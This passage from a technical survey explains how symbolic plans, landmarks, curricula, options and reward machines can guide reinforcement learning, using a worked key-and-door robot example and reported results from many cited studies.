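LAMA corrects this with two rules. It accepts a landmark when the landmark is true and LAMA had already accepted all the landmarks ordered before it in the previous state. An accepted landmark stays accepted. However, LAMA counts it as required again if it is now false and either belongs to the goal or must be true immediately before a landmark that LAMA has not yet accepted. The new count is the size of

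(L \ Accepted) ∪ RequiredAgain,

where L is the set of all landmarks, including the start facts.

At-B is true at the start, so LAMA accepts it in s0. When the robot goes to A, at-B becomes false, but the robot must be in B immediately before it unlocks the door. LAMA therefore includes at-B in the count until the robot returns to B.

| State | True distance | Landmarks never achieved | LAMA's count |
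|---|---|---|---|
| s0: in B, key in A | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| s1: in A, key in A | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| s2: in A with the key | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| s3: in B with the key | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| s4: in B, door unlocked | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s5: in C with the key | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Off the plan: in A with the key, door unlocked | 2 | 1 | 2 |

With the correction, the count falls when the robot carries the key back to B, and it rises from 1 to 2 if the robot leaves the unlocked door and returns to A. The simple count does not change in either case. But the first move no longer lowers the count, because the robot gains at-A but loses at-B. LAMA's count equals h-FF in all seven states, so neither changes on the first move.

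A reasonable ordering could remove that flat step. The robot has to leave B to get the key and then come back, so it is reasonable to order has-key before at-B. Karpas and Richter mention that a start fact can come after another landmark. At-B would then not be accepted in s0, and the count would be 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. LAMA cannot keep this ordering, because at-B must come before at-A, and at-A before has-key, which makes a cycle. LAMA breaks such cycles by removing a reasonable ordering. A designer who only wants a shaping signal could instead remove the ordering of at-B before at-A, which the start state already satisfies. The count would then equal the true distance in all seven states.

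Richter and Westphal found that the landmark count did not guide their planner competitively on its own, but it helped when combined with a variant of h-FF. They tested this on 270 competition problems, scoring each plan up to 1 point by its cost relative to the best known plan. Adding landmarks raised the total from 220 to 229 when the heuristics ignored action costs, and from 201 to 227 when they combined costs with distances. A designer could combine the landmark count with h-FF in the same way for shaping.

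### From a count to a potential

If we divide LAMA's count by its starting value of 4 and subtract the result from 1, the potentials of s0 to s4 are 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The potential of s5 is 0 because the episode ends there. With γ = 0.99, the shaping reward is 0 for walking to A and about 0.25 for each of the next three actions. The simple count gives s0 to s4 potentials of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75. The shaping reward is then about 0.25 for walking to A and −0.005 for carrying the key back to B, the same as for standing still with it in A.

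The agent's state must include the set of landmarks achieved so far, just as it must include the furthest plan step reached, because both counts can depend on that set. For example, with the simple count, a robot in B without the key has potential 0 at the start and 0.25 after visiting A.

In the key-and-door task, LAMA's count happens to depend only on the current facts, but a small change to the task makes this false. Suppose the robot can slide the key from B back into A. If it does so after fetching the key, the facts are the same as in s0, but the count is 3 instead of 4, although the true distance is 5 in both cases. LAMA requires has-key again because it is a goal fact. It does not require at-A again, because at-A has to come immediately before has-key, and LAMA has already accepted has-key.

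One extra bit per landmark is enough to store the set. Four landmarks allow 16 combinations, but the orderings in this task leave only five. *Viewing Landmarks as Temporally Extended Goals* (Wang, Baier and McIlraith, 2009) tracks orderings in a similar way for a planner. It adds a small finite-state machine for each ordering, which records whether neither landmark has been true, only the first has, both have, or the plan has broken the ordering.

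Wang and colleagues also object that a landmark count treats all landmarks as equally easy to achieve. In the key-and-door task, unlocking the door may take one movement and reaching A several hundred, but each changes the count by one. Their planner instead uses the finite-state machines inside a relaxed-plan heuristic, so its estimate includes the actions needed between landmarks. It solved 584 problems across 21 domains, while LAMA solved 551. The whole advantage came from one domain, where their planner solved 48 problems and LAMA solved 3. In the other 20 domains, LAMA solved 548 and their planner solved 536.

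Unlike a plan-step potential, a landmark count does not commit the agent to one plan. If the robot has to collect six flags, a plan-step potential rewards them only in the planner's order, while a landmark count rewards each flag whenever the robot picks it up. If the planner chooses a poor route, it therefore does less harm with a landmark count.

However, the count gives no guidance between landmarks, and tasks with more alternative solutions usually have fewer landmarks. The spare key removes at-A from the list even if the robot never finds that key. In a maze where every room has several entrances, the landmarks for collecting all six flags may be little more than the flags and the rooms containing them. A plan-step potential also rewards reaching the rooms in between. In Grzes and Kudenko's maze, SARSA did better with the plan potential than with a count of flags. The plan-step potential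 is probably the better choice when routes between landmarks are long and the designer trusts the plan.

### When to pursue the next landmark

Landmarks help most when they divide a long search into short ones. If there are two choices at every step and the goal is 20 steps away, a breadth-first search may have to examine about a million paths. If there is a landmark every five steps and the last one is the goal, the agent needs only four searches of 32 paths each. This assumes that whichever way the agent reaches a landmark, the next one is still five steps away. In practice, the quickest way to a landmark may lead to a state from which the goal is far away or unreachable.

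Chan, Roberts and Nau (2025) measured both effects in *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning*. Their method, LAMP, is an online planner, not a reinforcement learner. It has a model with the probabilities of all outcomes and simulates attempts, called rollouts, before each real action. It builds on UCT, a standard algorithm that mostly simulates actions that have done well so far but also tries those it has rarely simulated.

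To find landmarks in a task with random outcomes, LAMP replaces each action with a separate deterministic action for each possible outcome. Any successful attempt in the original task is then also a plan in the new one, so every landmark of the new task is a landmark of the original. An ordinary landmark program can therefore extract them.

LAMP estimates the value of each action a in state s twice, once for the current landmark φ and once for the final goal g. It chooses the action with the highest value of

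αQ_φ(s, a) + (1 − α)Q_g(s, a).

With α = 0 this is ordinary UCT, and with α = 1 the planner considers only the next landmark. Suppose one action has value 1 for the landmark and 1/8 for the goal, and another has 1/2 for the landmark and 1/4 for the goal. LAMP chooses the first whenever α is above 1/5, even though the second is better for the goal.

Chan and colleagues tested five values of α with 5 to 5,000 rollouts per decision, and ran each setting 75 times. An attempt failed if it had not reached the goal after 200 actions, and failed attempts count as 200 actions in the averages. The table shows some of the results.

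| Problem and measure | Rollouts | UCT (α = 0) | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks that may slip, average actions | 100 | 113.4 | 42.1 | 47.5 | 72.0 |
| Blocks that may slip, average actions | 5,000 | 19.8 | 16.1 | 16.5 | 18.4 |
| Elevators, average actions | 10 | 175.7 | 23.0 | 32.2 | 25.7 |
| Exploding blocks, success rate | 1,000 | 31% | 43% | 59% | 8% |
| Triangle tireworld, success rate | 1,000 | 100% | 41% | 33% | 12% |

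In the three domains without dead ends, LAMP was significantly better than UCT in 25 of 29 problems. Its advantage was largest with few rollouts, when UCT had little information about the distant goal. LAMP was significantly better in only 11 of 29 problems in the three domains with dead ends. A moderate weight on landmarks still helped in the exploding blocks domain, which has dead ends. Ignoring the final goal there was much worse than ignoring the landmarks.

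Chan and colleagues chose the triangle tireworld problem as a worst case. A car has to cross a road network where each move has a 50% chance of causing a flat tyre and only some places have spares. The quickest way to the first landmark leaves the only safe route. UCT found the safe route in every run with 200 or more rollouts. LAMP with α = 0.2 succeeded in at most 47% of runs, even with 5,000 rollouts, because the weight on the landmark does not shrink as the estimates improve.

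A landmark potential would not have this lasting effect, because the safe route stays optimal as long as the potential is zero when an episode ends with a stranded car. An untrained agent could still favour the unsafe road, because it earns the shaping reward for the landmark before it learns about the flat tyres. In tasks with dead ends, it therefore makes sense to check whether the quickest way to each landmark is also safe.

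### Learning landmarks from earlier plans

Ordinary landmarks name particular objects, such as one package and one truck, so a program must recompute them for each problem. Hanou, Dumančić and de Weerdt (2026), in *Revisiting Landmarks*, learn more general ones from solved problems. One of their landmarks for a delivery task is that a truck is carrying some package not yet at its destination. Landmarks can also form a loop, which the truck repeats until every package is delivered.

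The learning program receives the sequence of states from each solved problem, together with a large set of automatically generated features. It searches for a combination of features that becomes true in every sequence, as early as possible after the previous landmark. If the same landmarks recur in at least two sequences, it tries to find a loop and a condition for leaving it.

Hanou and colleagues first built the landmark graphs by hand for three domains to find out how useful such landmarks could be. They ran the same planner with a count of these landmarks and with h-add. In a domain about serving sandwiches to children, some with a gluten allergy, the planner solved all 30 problems with the landmark count and 4 with h-add. In delivery, it solved all 30 with the count and 29 with h-add. In ferry, where a boat transports cars, it solved 39 of 57 problems with the count and 49 with h-add,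 but it solved all 57 when the count was combined with an estimate of the distance to the next landmark. The ferry result supports the earlier point that a count alone gives too little guidance between landmarks.

The learned graphs were much weaker. With five training problems per domain, the program found a graph with a loop in only five of 20 domains. In the delivery domain, the learned graphs solved 10 to 12 of 30 problems, while h-add solved 29. In a baking domain, they solved 3 or 4, while h-add solved 8. A newspaper-delivery domain was the only one where they solved more problems than h-add and solved them faster.

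A learned landmark also has a weaker guarantee than one from the relaxed-task test. It was true in all the training plans, but another plan may not need it. If every training plan fetched the key from A, the program could learn that visiting A is a landmark even though a spare key hangs beside the door. A potential that used this false landmark would reward the robot for an unnecessary trip until experience corrected the error. If the symbolic model is available, the designer can run the relaxed-task test on a learned landmark in each new problem. A landmark that passes is genuine, while one that fails may still be genuine but needs further checking.

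## Training on subgoals in the order the model gives

A curriculum splits the task into stages, using the same plan or landmarks that potentials use to change the reward. The agent practises each stage until it succeeds reliably, then moves on to the next, instead of working through the whole task from the start as it does with potentials. The reward within a stage can be as simple as 1 for reaching the subgoal, because the subgoal is close enough to find by trial and error.

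### Four schedules

There are four common ways to turn an ordered list of subgoals into a training schedule.

| Schedule | In the key-and-door task | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| One option per subgoal | Learn "go to A", then "take key", and so on, as separate policies | An order, and a labelling function that detects each subgoal |
| Later starting points | Begin some episodes in A with the key, once the robot has got that far | Saved states, and an environment that can return to them |
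| Backwards from the goal | Begin at the unlocked door, then one plan step earlier, and so on | Resets to states the robot has not yet reached by itself |
| Small to large | Begin with rooms of 2 by 2 cells and grow them to 5 by 5 | A supply of solvable problems, and a policy that accepts every size |

Starting near the goal helps even when the agent receives only the original reward. Suppose the robot has only the five symbolic actions, always takes the one with the highest value and breaks ties at random. From s0, its first five successes take 40, 31, 22, 18 and 9 actions on average. The value of its first move rises above zero only after these 120 actions. If the robot instead starts in s4 and then starts one plan step earlier after each success, the five successes take 10, 11, 7, 13 and 9 actions, or 50 in total.

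The saving is larger when exploration can end an episode. If a robot moving at random has a 50% chance of falling down a stairwell in each of the five stages, it finishes one episode in 32 when it starts at the first stage and one in two when it starts at the last.

Changing the starting state doesn't change the best policy, because a Q-value depends only on what happens after a state. But the practice states should resemble those the robot will meet later. A person can set up the last stage by putting the key in the gripper and unlocking the door. If they also charge the battery each time, the robot may practise with more charge than it will have when it reaches that stage by itself.

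To train on small problems before large ones, the designer has to generate suitable problems. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) points out that random combinations of a task and an environment are less often solvable as the number of combinations grows. Even the solvable ones vary arbitrarily in difficulty, so problems that are impossible or much too hard come to dominate training. The paper builds on unsupervised environment design, a family of methods for automatically generating solvable and progressively harder environments. With a symbolic model, a planner can discard problems that have no plan and sort the rest by plan length. Plan length is only a rough measure of difficulty, since some symbolic actions need far more movements than others.

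### One option per subgoal

An option is a learned sub-policy with a set of states in which it may start and a condition that ends it. In the key-and-door task, the option "unlock" may start when the robot is in B with the key, and it ends when the door is unlocked. *A Hierarchical Goal-Biased Curriculum for Training Reinforcement Learning* (Patra, Cavolowsky and colleagues, 2021) adds conditions that must hold while the option runs. For example, the option fails if the robot drops the key on the way to the door.

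Their program trains the options in plan order. Each practice episode starts from a state in which the preceding option ended, and the program saves the new end states for the option that follows. The robot therefore practises unlocking from the positions where "go to B" leaves it. If the environment can't return to saved states, the program can run the earlier options first, but this uses more steps and fails whenever an earlier option fails.

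Patra and colleagues tested the method in six small grid worlds, where an agent had to deliver a ball to a corner. In the two hardest, the agent needed ten skills, including finding a key, unlocking a door and putting the key down so it could carry the ball. For each skill, it received a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, and lost 0.01 per step. Training all ten skills took 1.5 million steps, about 500,000 of which were spent searching for the key. Skills that needed just one action from the right position, such as unlocking the door, took fewer than 50,000 steps each.

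The trained skills then completed the delivery in all 25 test runs for each goal. A single policy trained on the whole delivery still had close to the worst possible reward after 10 million steps. The researchers did not add shaping to the single policy's reward, so the comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from the training order and how much from the intermediate rewards. They wrote the hierarchy of goals by hand, and the planner used it to work out the sequence of skills.

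Their program moves on to the next skill when performance on the current one has converged. A designer who uses a fixed success rate instead should set it high, because errors accumulate. If ten skills each succeed 95% of the time, independently, the whole sequence succeeds about 60% of the time, compared with about 90% if each skill succeeds 99% of the time. Continuing to train the earlier skills while the agent learns the later ones can therefore help.

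### Several skills for one landmark

An option can also reach its subgoal every time and still leave the agent unable to finish the task. *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity* (Guan, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) describes a household robot that has to reach a place behind a locked door. Only one of several keys fits, and the robot must recharge on the way or its battery will be empty once it has opened the door. The person who wrote the model may not have known either of these facts.

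An agent with one option for has-key learns to pick up the nearest key, because that earns the reward soonest. Similarly, its option for opening the door skips the charging dock. The labelling function correctly marks both landmarks as achieved, but the agent is then holding the wrong key or has no power left.

Guan and colleagues' solution is to learn several skills for each landmark, which end in different low-level states, and to find out by trial which of them lead to the goal. The method works as follows:

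1. Extract the landmarks and their order from the symbolic model, using the procedure of Keyder and colleagues. At least one real route to the goal must be consistent with some plan in the model, but the model can otherwise be wrong.
2. Create k skills for each landmark. Each skill is an option that ends as soon as the landmark is true.
3. At the start of an episode, choose a sequence of landmarks that respects their order.
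4. For each landmark in turn, let a second learner, the meta-controller, choose one of the k skills. The skill then acts until it reaches the landmark or runs out of time.
5. If the skill fails, give it a reward of 0 and restart the episode. If it succeeds, give it the reward below and start the next skill from the state where it ended.
6. Update the meta-controller by Q-learning, with a reward for reaching the final goal.

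The reward for skill z in state s, when it is pursuing landmark f, is

R(s) = 1 + α log p(z | s) if f is true in s, and 0 otherwise.

The term p(z | s) is the probability that z was the skill in use, given that a skill for this landmark ended in s. The program estimates it by counting how often each skill has ended there. If no other skill ends in s, the probability is 1 and the logarithm is 0, so the skill earns the full reward. If others often end there too, it earns less. The penalty is always smaller than 1, so reaching the landmark is better than missing it. The diversity term applies only in states that satisfy the landmark, so a skill earns nothing for reaching unusual states elsewhere.

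Suppose room A of the key-and-door task contains two keys, and the nearer one does not fit the door. With k = 2 and α = 0.5, two skills that both fetch the nearer key earn 1 + 0.5 log 0.5 ≈ 0.65 each. If one skill switches to the other key, it earns 1, and the skill that stays eventually earns 1 too. The meta-controller then learns that only one of the two skills leads to an opened door. Guan and colleagues illustrate the aim with three coloured keys and one skill for each.

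Guan and colleagues prove that a skill gains by moving to end states that no other skill reaches. However, they treat the landmark reward as worth the same wherever the skill ends, although a skill that takes longer receives a more discounted reward. With γ = 0.99 and the numbers above, the skill gains by switching only if the second key is at most 42 movements further away, because 0.99⁴³ is less than 0.65. A long detour to a charging dock could therefore require a larger α or a discount factor closer to 1.

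The meta-controller's state is the sequence of skills used so far in the episode. This is compact when there are few skills, but the number of sequences grows quickly. Five landmarks with three skills each give 243 complete sequences for a single ordering. The meta-controller starts by choosing at random, and each time the agent reaches the final goal, the proportion of random choices is multiplied by 0.9, so it falls to about 5% after 29 successes. In practice, the researchers also gave the meta-controller a bonus of 1 for each subgoal reached, because the final reward alone was too rare to learn from easily.

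The designer usually doesn't know how many skills a landmark needs. With too few, the agent may never try the right key, and unnecessary ones waste training. The version with a curriculum adds skills gradually, whenever the proportion of random actions in any skill drops below 0.3, until it reaches a set maximum. Raw counts would make every outcome of a recently added skill look unlikely, because the skill has had fewer attempts. The program corrects for this by estimating separately how often each skill was used and where it ends when used.

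### Results with incomplete models

Guan and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, each with a symbolic model that omitted something important. The table also shows what an agent learned when it had only one skill per landmark.

| Task | What the model omitted | What one skill per landmark learned |
|---|---|---|
| Household, version 1 | Only one key fits | To take the nearest key |
| Household, version 2 | The door is locked and the robot must recharge | To open the door without recharging |
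| Minecraft | A ladder needs several pieces of wood | To bring one piece to the workshop |
| Mario | The ladder breaks after one use, and the door needs a second, hidden key | To climb down the ladder and ignore the hidden key |

In the Mario task, the character has to go down through a tube, which the model also omitted, to keep the ladder intact for the way back up.

The skill-diversity method solved all four tasks with high average success rates over ten random seeds, while all four baselines failed. The most informative baseline used the same meta-controller and low-level learners but learned only one skill per landmark and had no diversity reward, so its failures come from those two differences.

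Another baseline learned one policy for each symbolic action and followed the plan. It failed in the household tasks because, in the symbolic model, passing through the door leaves the robot in the final room with the door ajar. The door actually closes behind the robot, so no state has both effects and the policy for that action could never succeed. In Minecraft, this baseline also collected only one piece of wood, and in Mario it always went down by the ladder.

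The remaining baselines trained a single policy for the whole task. One received only the goal reward, and the other also received a shaping reward whose potential was the number of landmarks achieved. Guan and colleagues attribute these baselines' failures to the length of the tasks, but the exploration schedule may also have contributed. These agents halved their rate of random actions about every 138 episodes, whether or not they had ever reached the goal, while the meta-controller reduced its random choices only after successes. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against using one skill per landmark than against shaping.

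In a version of Mario where the agent saw images, the method had a success rate of 0.9, about the same as in the original version. Since exact images rarely repeat, the program grouped similar ones and counted visits to each group. When the researchers repeated the experiments with complete and correct models, the skill-diversity method, the agent with one skill per landmark and the agent that followed the plan all had a success rate of 1.0. The extra skills are therefore needed only when the model leaves out something important.

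### Using the subgoals only during training

An agent that uses options needs a way to choose among them after training. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud, 2026) instead trains a single policy that receives the final goal but not the planner's subgoals, which only guide its training. The paper's tasks pose a problem similar to the wrong key. A hopping robot can reach the next position with a large jump but land so badly that it falls and never reaches later ones.

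In their method, a value network learns a separate estimate for each subgoal gᵢ that the agent still has to reach on the way to the final goal g. The policy then tries to maximise the sum

V(s, g₁, g) + V(s, g₂, g) + … + V(s, g, g),

where V(s, gᵢ, g) is the expected discounted reward for reaching gᵢ when the policy is pursuing g. A jump that reaches g₁ but ends in a fall scores well on the first term and badly on all the others. Training takes more computation as the number of subgoals grows, but the finished policy needs no planner.

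The researchers compared the new method with four others on five simulated movement tasks, using 30 random seeds and a handmade planner. An agent without subgoals did well when the furthest goal was about 40 steps away, but usually failed on goals more than 100 steps away. A method that trained the policy to act as if it were heading for a subgoal halfway along the plan worked in three tasks but did poorly with the hopping and walking robots. The new method was at or near the top in every task and had the best average.

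Potential-based shaping did badly in most of the tasks, but Serris and colleagues used minus the number of remaining subgoals as the potential, which has the same drawbacks as the negative potential in the earlier stairwell example. They did not test a potential based on completed subgoals. A direct reward for shortening the plan, with no discount in the difference and no correction at terminal states, did much better than the potential they used. It was the best method for hopping and walking, although it does not guarantee policy invariance.

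### Where the options come from

So far, people have supplied the facts that define the subgoals. Large language models are another source because they already contain much general knowledge about tasks. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes several ways to use them. Some methods define an option's reward using a pretrained model's numerical representations, while others use the model to evaluate the agent's behaviour or to write a reward function as code. In each case, the agent must still learn to carry out the behaviour, which the overview identifies as the main difficulty.

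*LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with a planner. The agent first acts at random until some fact changes. The program records the change as a new symbolic action and starts training an option for it. The planner then arranges the known actions into plans with higher total reward, and the agent explores again after completing a plan. The symbolic actions come from experience, but the facts are written by hand.

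The language model labels each option. For instance, an option that starts with the robot holding coffee and ends with the coffee delivered is labeled "act(coffee, office)". When the agent discovers a new option, the program looks for a stored one with the same label and reuses its policy. The program stores only options with a success rate above a threshold, which was 0.95 in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

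In that game, the model gave the same label to walking between two ladders with and without a key, so the agent could use one policy for both. Yao and colleagues merge options like this because the facts may record a difference that doesn't matter, whereas Guan and colleagues split a landmark into several skills because the facts may not capture an important difference. Merging would suit the walk from A to B in the key-and-door task, which is the same with or without the key, but it would do harm if the two situations required different movements. As a safeguard, the program compares the stored policy with the new one and keeps whichever is more accurate.

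Yao and colleagues tested the system in an office where the agent delivered coffee, mail or both. The system learned faster than an earlier one that used the same planning method without a language model, whether it began with the single deliveries or the combined one. The gain was clearest just after a change of task, when stored options became useful. The prompt listed the permitted start and end labels and explained what each fact meant. The experiment is therefore evidence that a language model can match skills across tasks, but it provides little evidence about whether the model can find good subgoals by itself.

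An agent can also learn subgoals without a symbolic model or a language model. Pastukhov (2025), in *Solving Sokoban using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Landmarks*, trained six levels of policies for a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. Each level above the lowest proposes an intermediate state, and the level below handles the two halves of the route. The lowest level outputs the moves. The paper calls these states landmarks too, but they need not occur in every solution.

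On unseen puzzles with four boxes, one call to the top level solved 13%. The system needs a complete target state, including the player's final position, which the puzzle doesn't specify. Trying every possible final position raised the figure to 46%, and adding a search with 36,000 calls per puzzle raised it to more than 90%. With this approach, the designer doesn't have to write facts and preconditions, but does need a simulator that can start from any state and test proposed moves. A designer with a symbolic model and a slow physical robot already has the facts and preconditions but lacks such a simulator.

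### What a fixed decomposition rules out

Unlike potential-based shaping, a fixed set of options can rule out the best policy. Suppose a spare key hangs beside the door in B, but the robot's only option for getting a key starts in A. If the planned route takes 40 movements and the route with the spare key takes 15, their returns with γ = 0.99 are 0.68 and 0.87. More training can't close this gap, because no sequence of the robot's options picks up the spare key.

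A strict reward for following the plan creates a similar bias without dividing the policy into options. In *Learning from Less* (2025), a symbolic planner rewards the agent only for completing the planned steps in order. A robot that took the spare key would have skipped the step of going to A, so unlocking the door would earn no reward from the planner. The robot could still learn the shorter route from the environment's reward, but the planner would keep rewarding the longer one.

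Having several skills per landmark loosens the restriction. If the model specifies only that the robot needs some key, one of the skills for has-key can fetch the spare. But the meta-controller's published update rule has no discount factor, so it gives the same value to a long successful sequence as to a short one. Although each skill favors short routes to its own landmark, nothing in the method makes the whole route short.

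The designer can also leave the agent a way around the subgoals. Chan and colleagues describe an earlier planning method with a "safety net", in which the planner ignores the landmarks and heads directly for the final goal if the next landmark proves unreachable. A learning agent could similarly keep its basic movements alongside the options. This restores the shorter route but also brings back some of the long search that the options were meant to avoid. The designer could instead use the options only to collect the first successes, then train a single policy on those episodes and let it continue learning with the original reward. That policy can leave the planned route if it still explores enough to find the spare key.

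## Building reward machines from plans

A reward machine tracks the stage the task has reached and builds the order of the subgoals into the reward, whereas options build that order into the agent's controller. Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

### A machine for the key-and-door plan

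Toro Icarte and colleagues define a reward machine over a set of facts as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩. U is a finite set of machine states, u₀ is the initial state, and F is a set of terminal states. The transition function δᵤ takes the current machine state and the set of facts that are now true, and returns the next machine state. In a simple reward machine, the reward function δᵣ takes the same two inputs and returns a number. In the general form, it returns a reward function r(s, a, s′), so the reward can also depend on details such as how hard a motor pushed.

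When the agent takes action a and moves from s to s′, the labelling function L reports the facts. The machine then moves from u to u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and the agent receives δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)). The five-step plan for the key-and-door task gives this machine:

| Machine state | What the robot has done | Facts that advance the machine | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | Nothing yet | at-A | u1 | 0 |
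| u1 | Been in A | has-key | u2 | 0 |
| u2 | Taken the key | at-B | u3 | 0 |
| u3 | Brought the key to B | unlocked | u4 | 0 |
| u4 | Unlocked the door | at-C and has-key | end | 1 |

The machine stays in its current state for any other facts. The last row requires both goal facts, so a robot that drops the key after unlocking the door gets no reward for entering C without it.

This machine never moves backwards. If the robot carries the key from B back to A, the machine stays in u3. Its state therefore records the furthest plan step reached, which is the extra variable a history-dependent potential needs.

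Reward machines can also have branches and loops. They can distinguish any histories that regular expressions can, but they can't count without limit. For example, a machine can reward the third visit to A, but it can't always determine whether the robot has visited A and C equally often if episodes can be arbitrarily long.

### Learning on pairs of states

The same movement can earn a reward at one stage and nothing at another, so the agent has to learn a value Q(s, u, a) for each action a in each pair (s, u) of environment state and machine state. The process is Markov on these pairs, so ordinary Q-learning converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions. The key-and-door robot has 300 × 5 = 1,500 pairs before the end of the task, although many of them, such as a locked door in u4, cannot occur.

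Since the agent has the complete machine, it can work out after each real step what the machine would have done in every other state. For each machine state ū, it computes the next state δᵤ(ū, L(s, a, s′)) and the reward δᵣ(ū, L(s, a, s′)), then uses both to update Q(s, ū, a). Toro Icarte and colleagues call these counterfactual experiences.

Suppose all the doors are open, the robot's state is just the cell it occupies, and its task is to visit A and then C. If it enters C first, it earns nothing. But the same movement would have earned 1 if the robot had already visited A, so the program also updates the entry for that movement in the stage after A. When the robot first reaches A, it therefore already has some information about how to finish.

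Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy with these extra updates. The proof assumes that an action has the same effect on the environment in every machine state. This assumption would fail in the key-and-door task if the designer left the lock out of s and used only u4 to record that it was open. Each bump against the locked door in u0 would then count as evidence that the door is also closed in u4. If s includes the key and the lock, the updates are valid but mostly concern impossible pairs, such as u3 without a key. Counterfactual experiences are therefore most useful when the machine records something that affects the reward but not the effects of actions on the environment.

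In the 2020 experiments, counterfactual experiences led to much faster learning than plain Q-learning on pairs in two grid worlds. In another test, a simulated cheetah-like robot had to run back and forth between two points. With counterfactual experiences it averaged nine laps in 1,000 steps, while an agent without them was still no better than random after 30 million training steps. A version with one option per machine transition completed about six laps, because each option ran at full speed to its own target and overshot.

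The options did better in a second task, where the robot had to pass a row of points and received the main reward only at the last. With options, the robot reached the last point in under 90 steps. With counterfactual experiences, it needed 120 steps in some runs, and its performance was unreliable. Running towards the first point provides no experience of reaching the last one, whichever machine state the program substitutes.

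### A potential from the machine

A machine that gives its only reward at the end is still a sparse reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute a potential from it by value iteration. The program sets v(u) to zero for every machine state and then repeats

v(u) ← max [δᵣ(u, σ) + γ v(δᵤ(u, σ))]

until nothing changes, where the maximum runs over all sets of facts σ. This treats the machine as a small task of its own, in which the agent can trigger any transition in a single step. In the key-and-door machine, a state with d transitions left has the value γ^(d−1). With γ = 0.99, the values rise from 0.96 in u0 to 1 in u4.

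They then set Φ(s, u) = −v(u), with zero in terminal states. This potential is negative, so it has the drawbacks described earlier. The table compares it with two positive alternatives in the key-and-door task. The last column uses a discount of 0.7 per machine transition, which corresponds to about 35 movements.

| Event | Φ = −v | Φ = +v | Φ = +v, with a discount of 0.7 per transition |
|---|---|---|---|
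| Wait in B at the start | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.002 |
| Reach A for the first time | 0 | 0 | +0.07 |
| Fall down the stairwell in A without the key | +0.97 | −0.97 | −0.24 |
| Enter C with the key, including the goal reward | +2 | 0 | +0.3 |

With the negative potential, the robot earns nothing for making progress. It only receives slightly more for waiting at a later stage than at an earlier one. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that the agent also gets a positive reward for entering a bad terminal state.

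In their experiments, this potential helped Q-learning in the grid worlds, with and without counterfactual experiences, but made every method worse when one network learned ten tasks with moving balls. The gain in the grid worlds may have little to do with guidance, because the shaped learners may have started closer to the correct values. The Q-tables started at 2, although the return in a task such as delivering coffee is at most 1. By Wiewiora's equivalence, adding the negative potential is the same as starting the coffee task's Q-values at 1.1 before the robot has the coffee and at 1.0 afterwards.

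*PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) tested the same potential on harder robot tasks. It specifies tasks in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "eventually hold the cube, and never enter the red zone", and translates each formula into an automaton, which tracks progress much like a reward machine. In a task with two drones, agents with the negative potential first learned to crash into the boundary, which ended the episode and earned the bonus. These agents took about 10 million steps to catch up with unshaped agents and were only slightly better afterwards. With a robot arm that had to move cubes, the shaped agents learned no more than the unshaped agents, which almost never succeeded.

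The sign is not the only problem, because a potential computed from the automaton alone is constant within each stage. Cloete and colleagues therefore use a potential that also depends on the environment state:

Φ(s, u) = c₁ρ(next subgoal) − c₂ρ(facts to avoid),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The score ρ lies between −1 and 1 and is positive only when the facts in question hold. For picking up a cube, the designer can supply a rough measure g, such as minus the distance from the gripper to the cube, and the program computes ρ = g/(k + |g|). It adjusts the scale k to the distances that occur in training, but keeps it fixed within an episode so that the potentials still cancel. With k = 1 metre, ρ is −0.5 at a distance of 1 metre and −0.2 at 25 centimetres.

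When a subgoal consists of several facts, the designer marks those that usually stay true once achieved, and the potential guides the arm to achieve them first. For example, if the arm has to hold a cube at a target position, the designer marks holding the cube. Using the lowest of the facts' scores instead would draw the gripper to a point between the cube and the target.

With this potential, success rates in the cube tasks rose from near zero to between 75.7% and 97.1%. Without the rule about which facts come first, they levelled off at around 10%. Shaping helped little or not at all in a grid world and in a navigation task with a four-legged robot, where exploration was probably not the main difficulty.

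Because the formula measures only the current subgoal, the potential drops when the automaton advances to a distant one. For example, if the next subgoal after grasping the key scores −0.8 and c₁ = 1, a successful grasp brings a shaping penalty of about 0.8. This doesn't change the best policy, but an untrained agent may be slow to learn that the penalty is worth accepting.

Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, avoid most of this drop by combining the machine's values with progress inside a stage. For a transition from u to u′ with reward r, their potential is

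(1 − p) v(u) + p (r + γv(u′)),

where p estimates, between 0 and 1, how close the agent is to triggering the transition. If there are several transitions, the program takes the highest result. As p approaches 1, the potential approaches the discounted value of the next stage, so it barely changes when the machine advances. In their experiments, a model that reads images and text supplied p, and this extra signal sped up learning without changing the final performance.

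They also discount each machine transition more heavily than an ordinary step, because a transition takes many movements. For a chain like the key-and-door machine, the values v then equal the exponential plan-step potential of Müller and colleagues, with base 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 in the last column of the table. Value iteration extends that potential to machines with branches.

### From one plan to a machine

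The key-and-door machine follows the construction for sequential plans that Illanes and colleagues gave in 2019. Its state tracks how many actions have been completed. It moves to the next state when the labelling function detects the result of the next action, and it gives a reward of 1 at the end of the plan.

A sequential plan often fixes an order that the task does not require. If a robot has to deliver coffee and mail to an office, it must fetch each item before delivering it, but it can fetch them in either order. A partial-order plan is a set of actions with only the necessary ordering constraints. The delivery task has four actions and two constraints, which allow six sequences.

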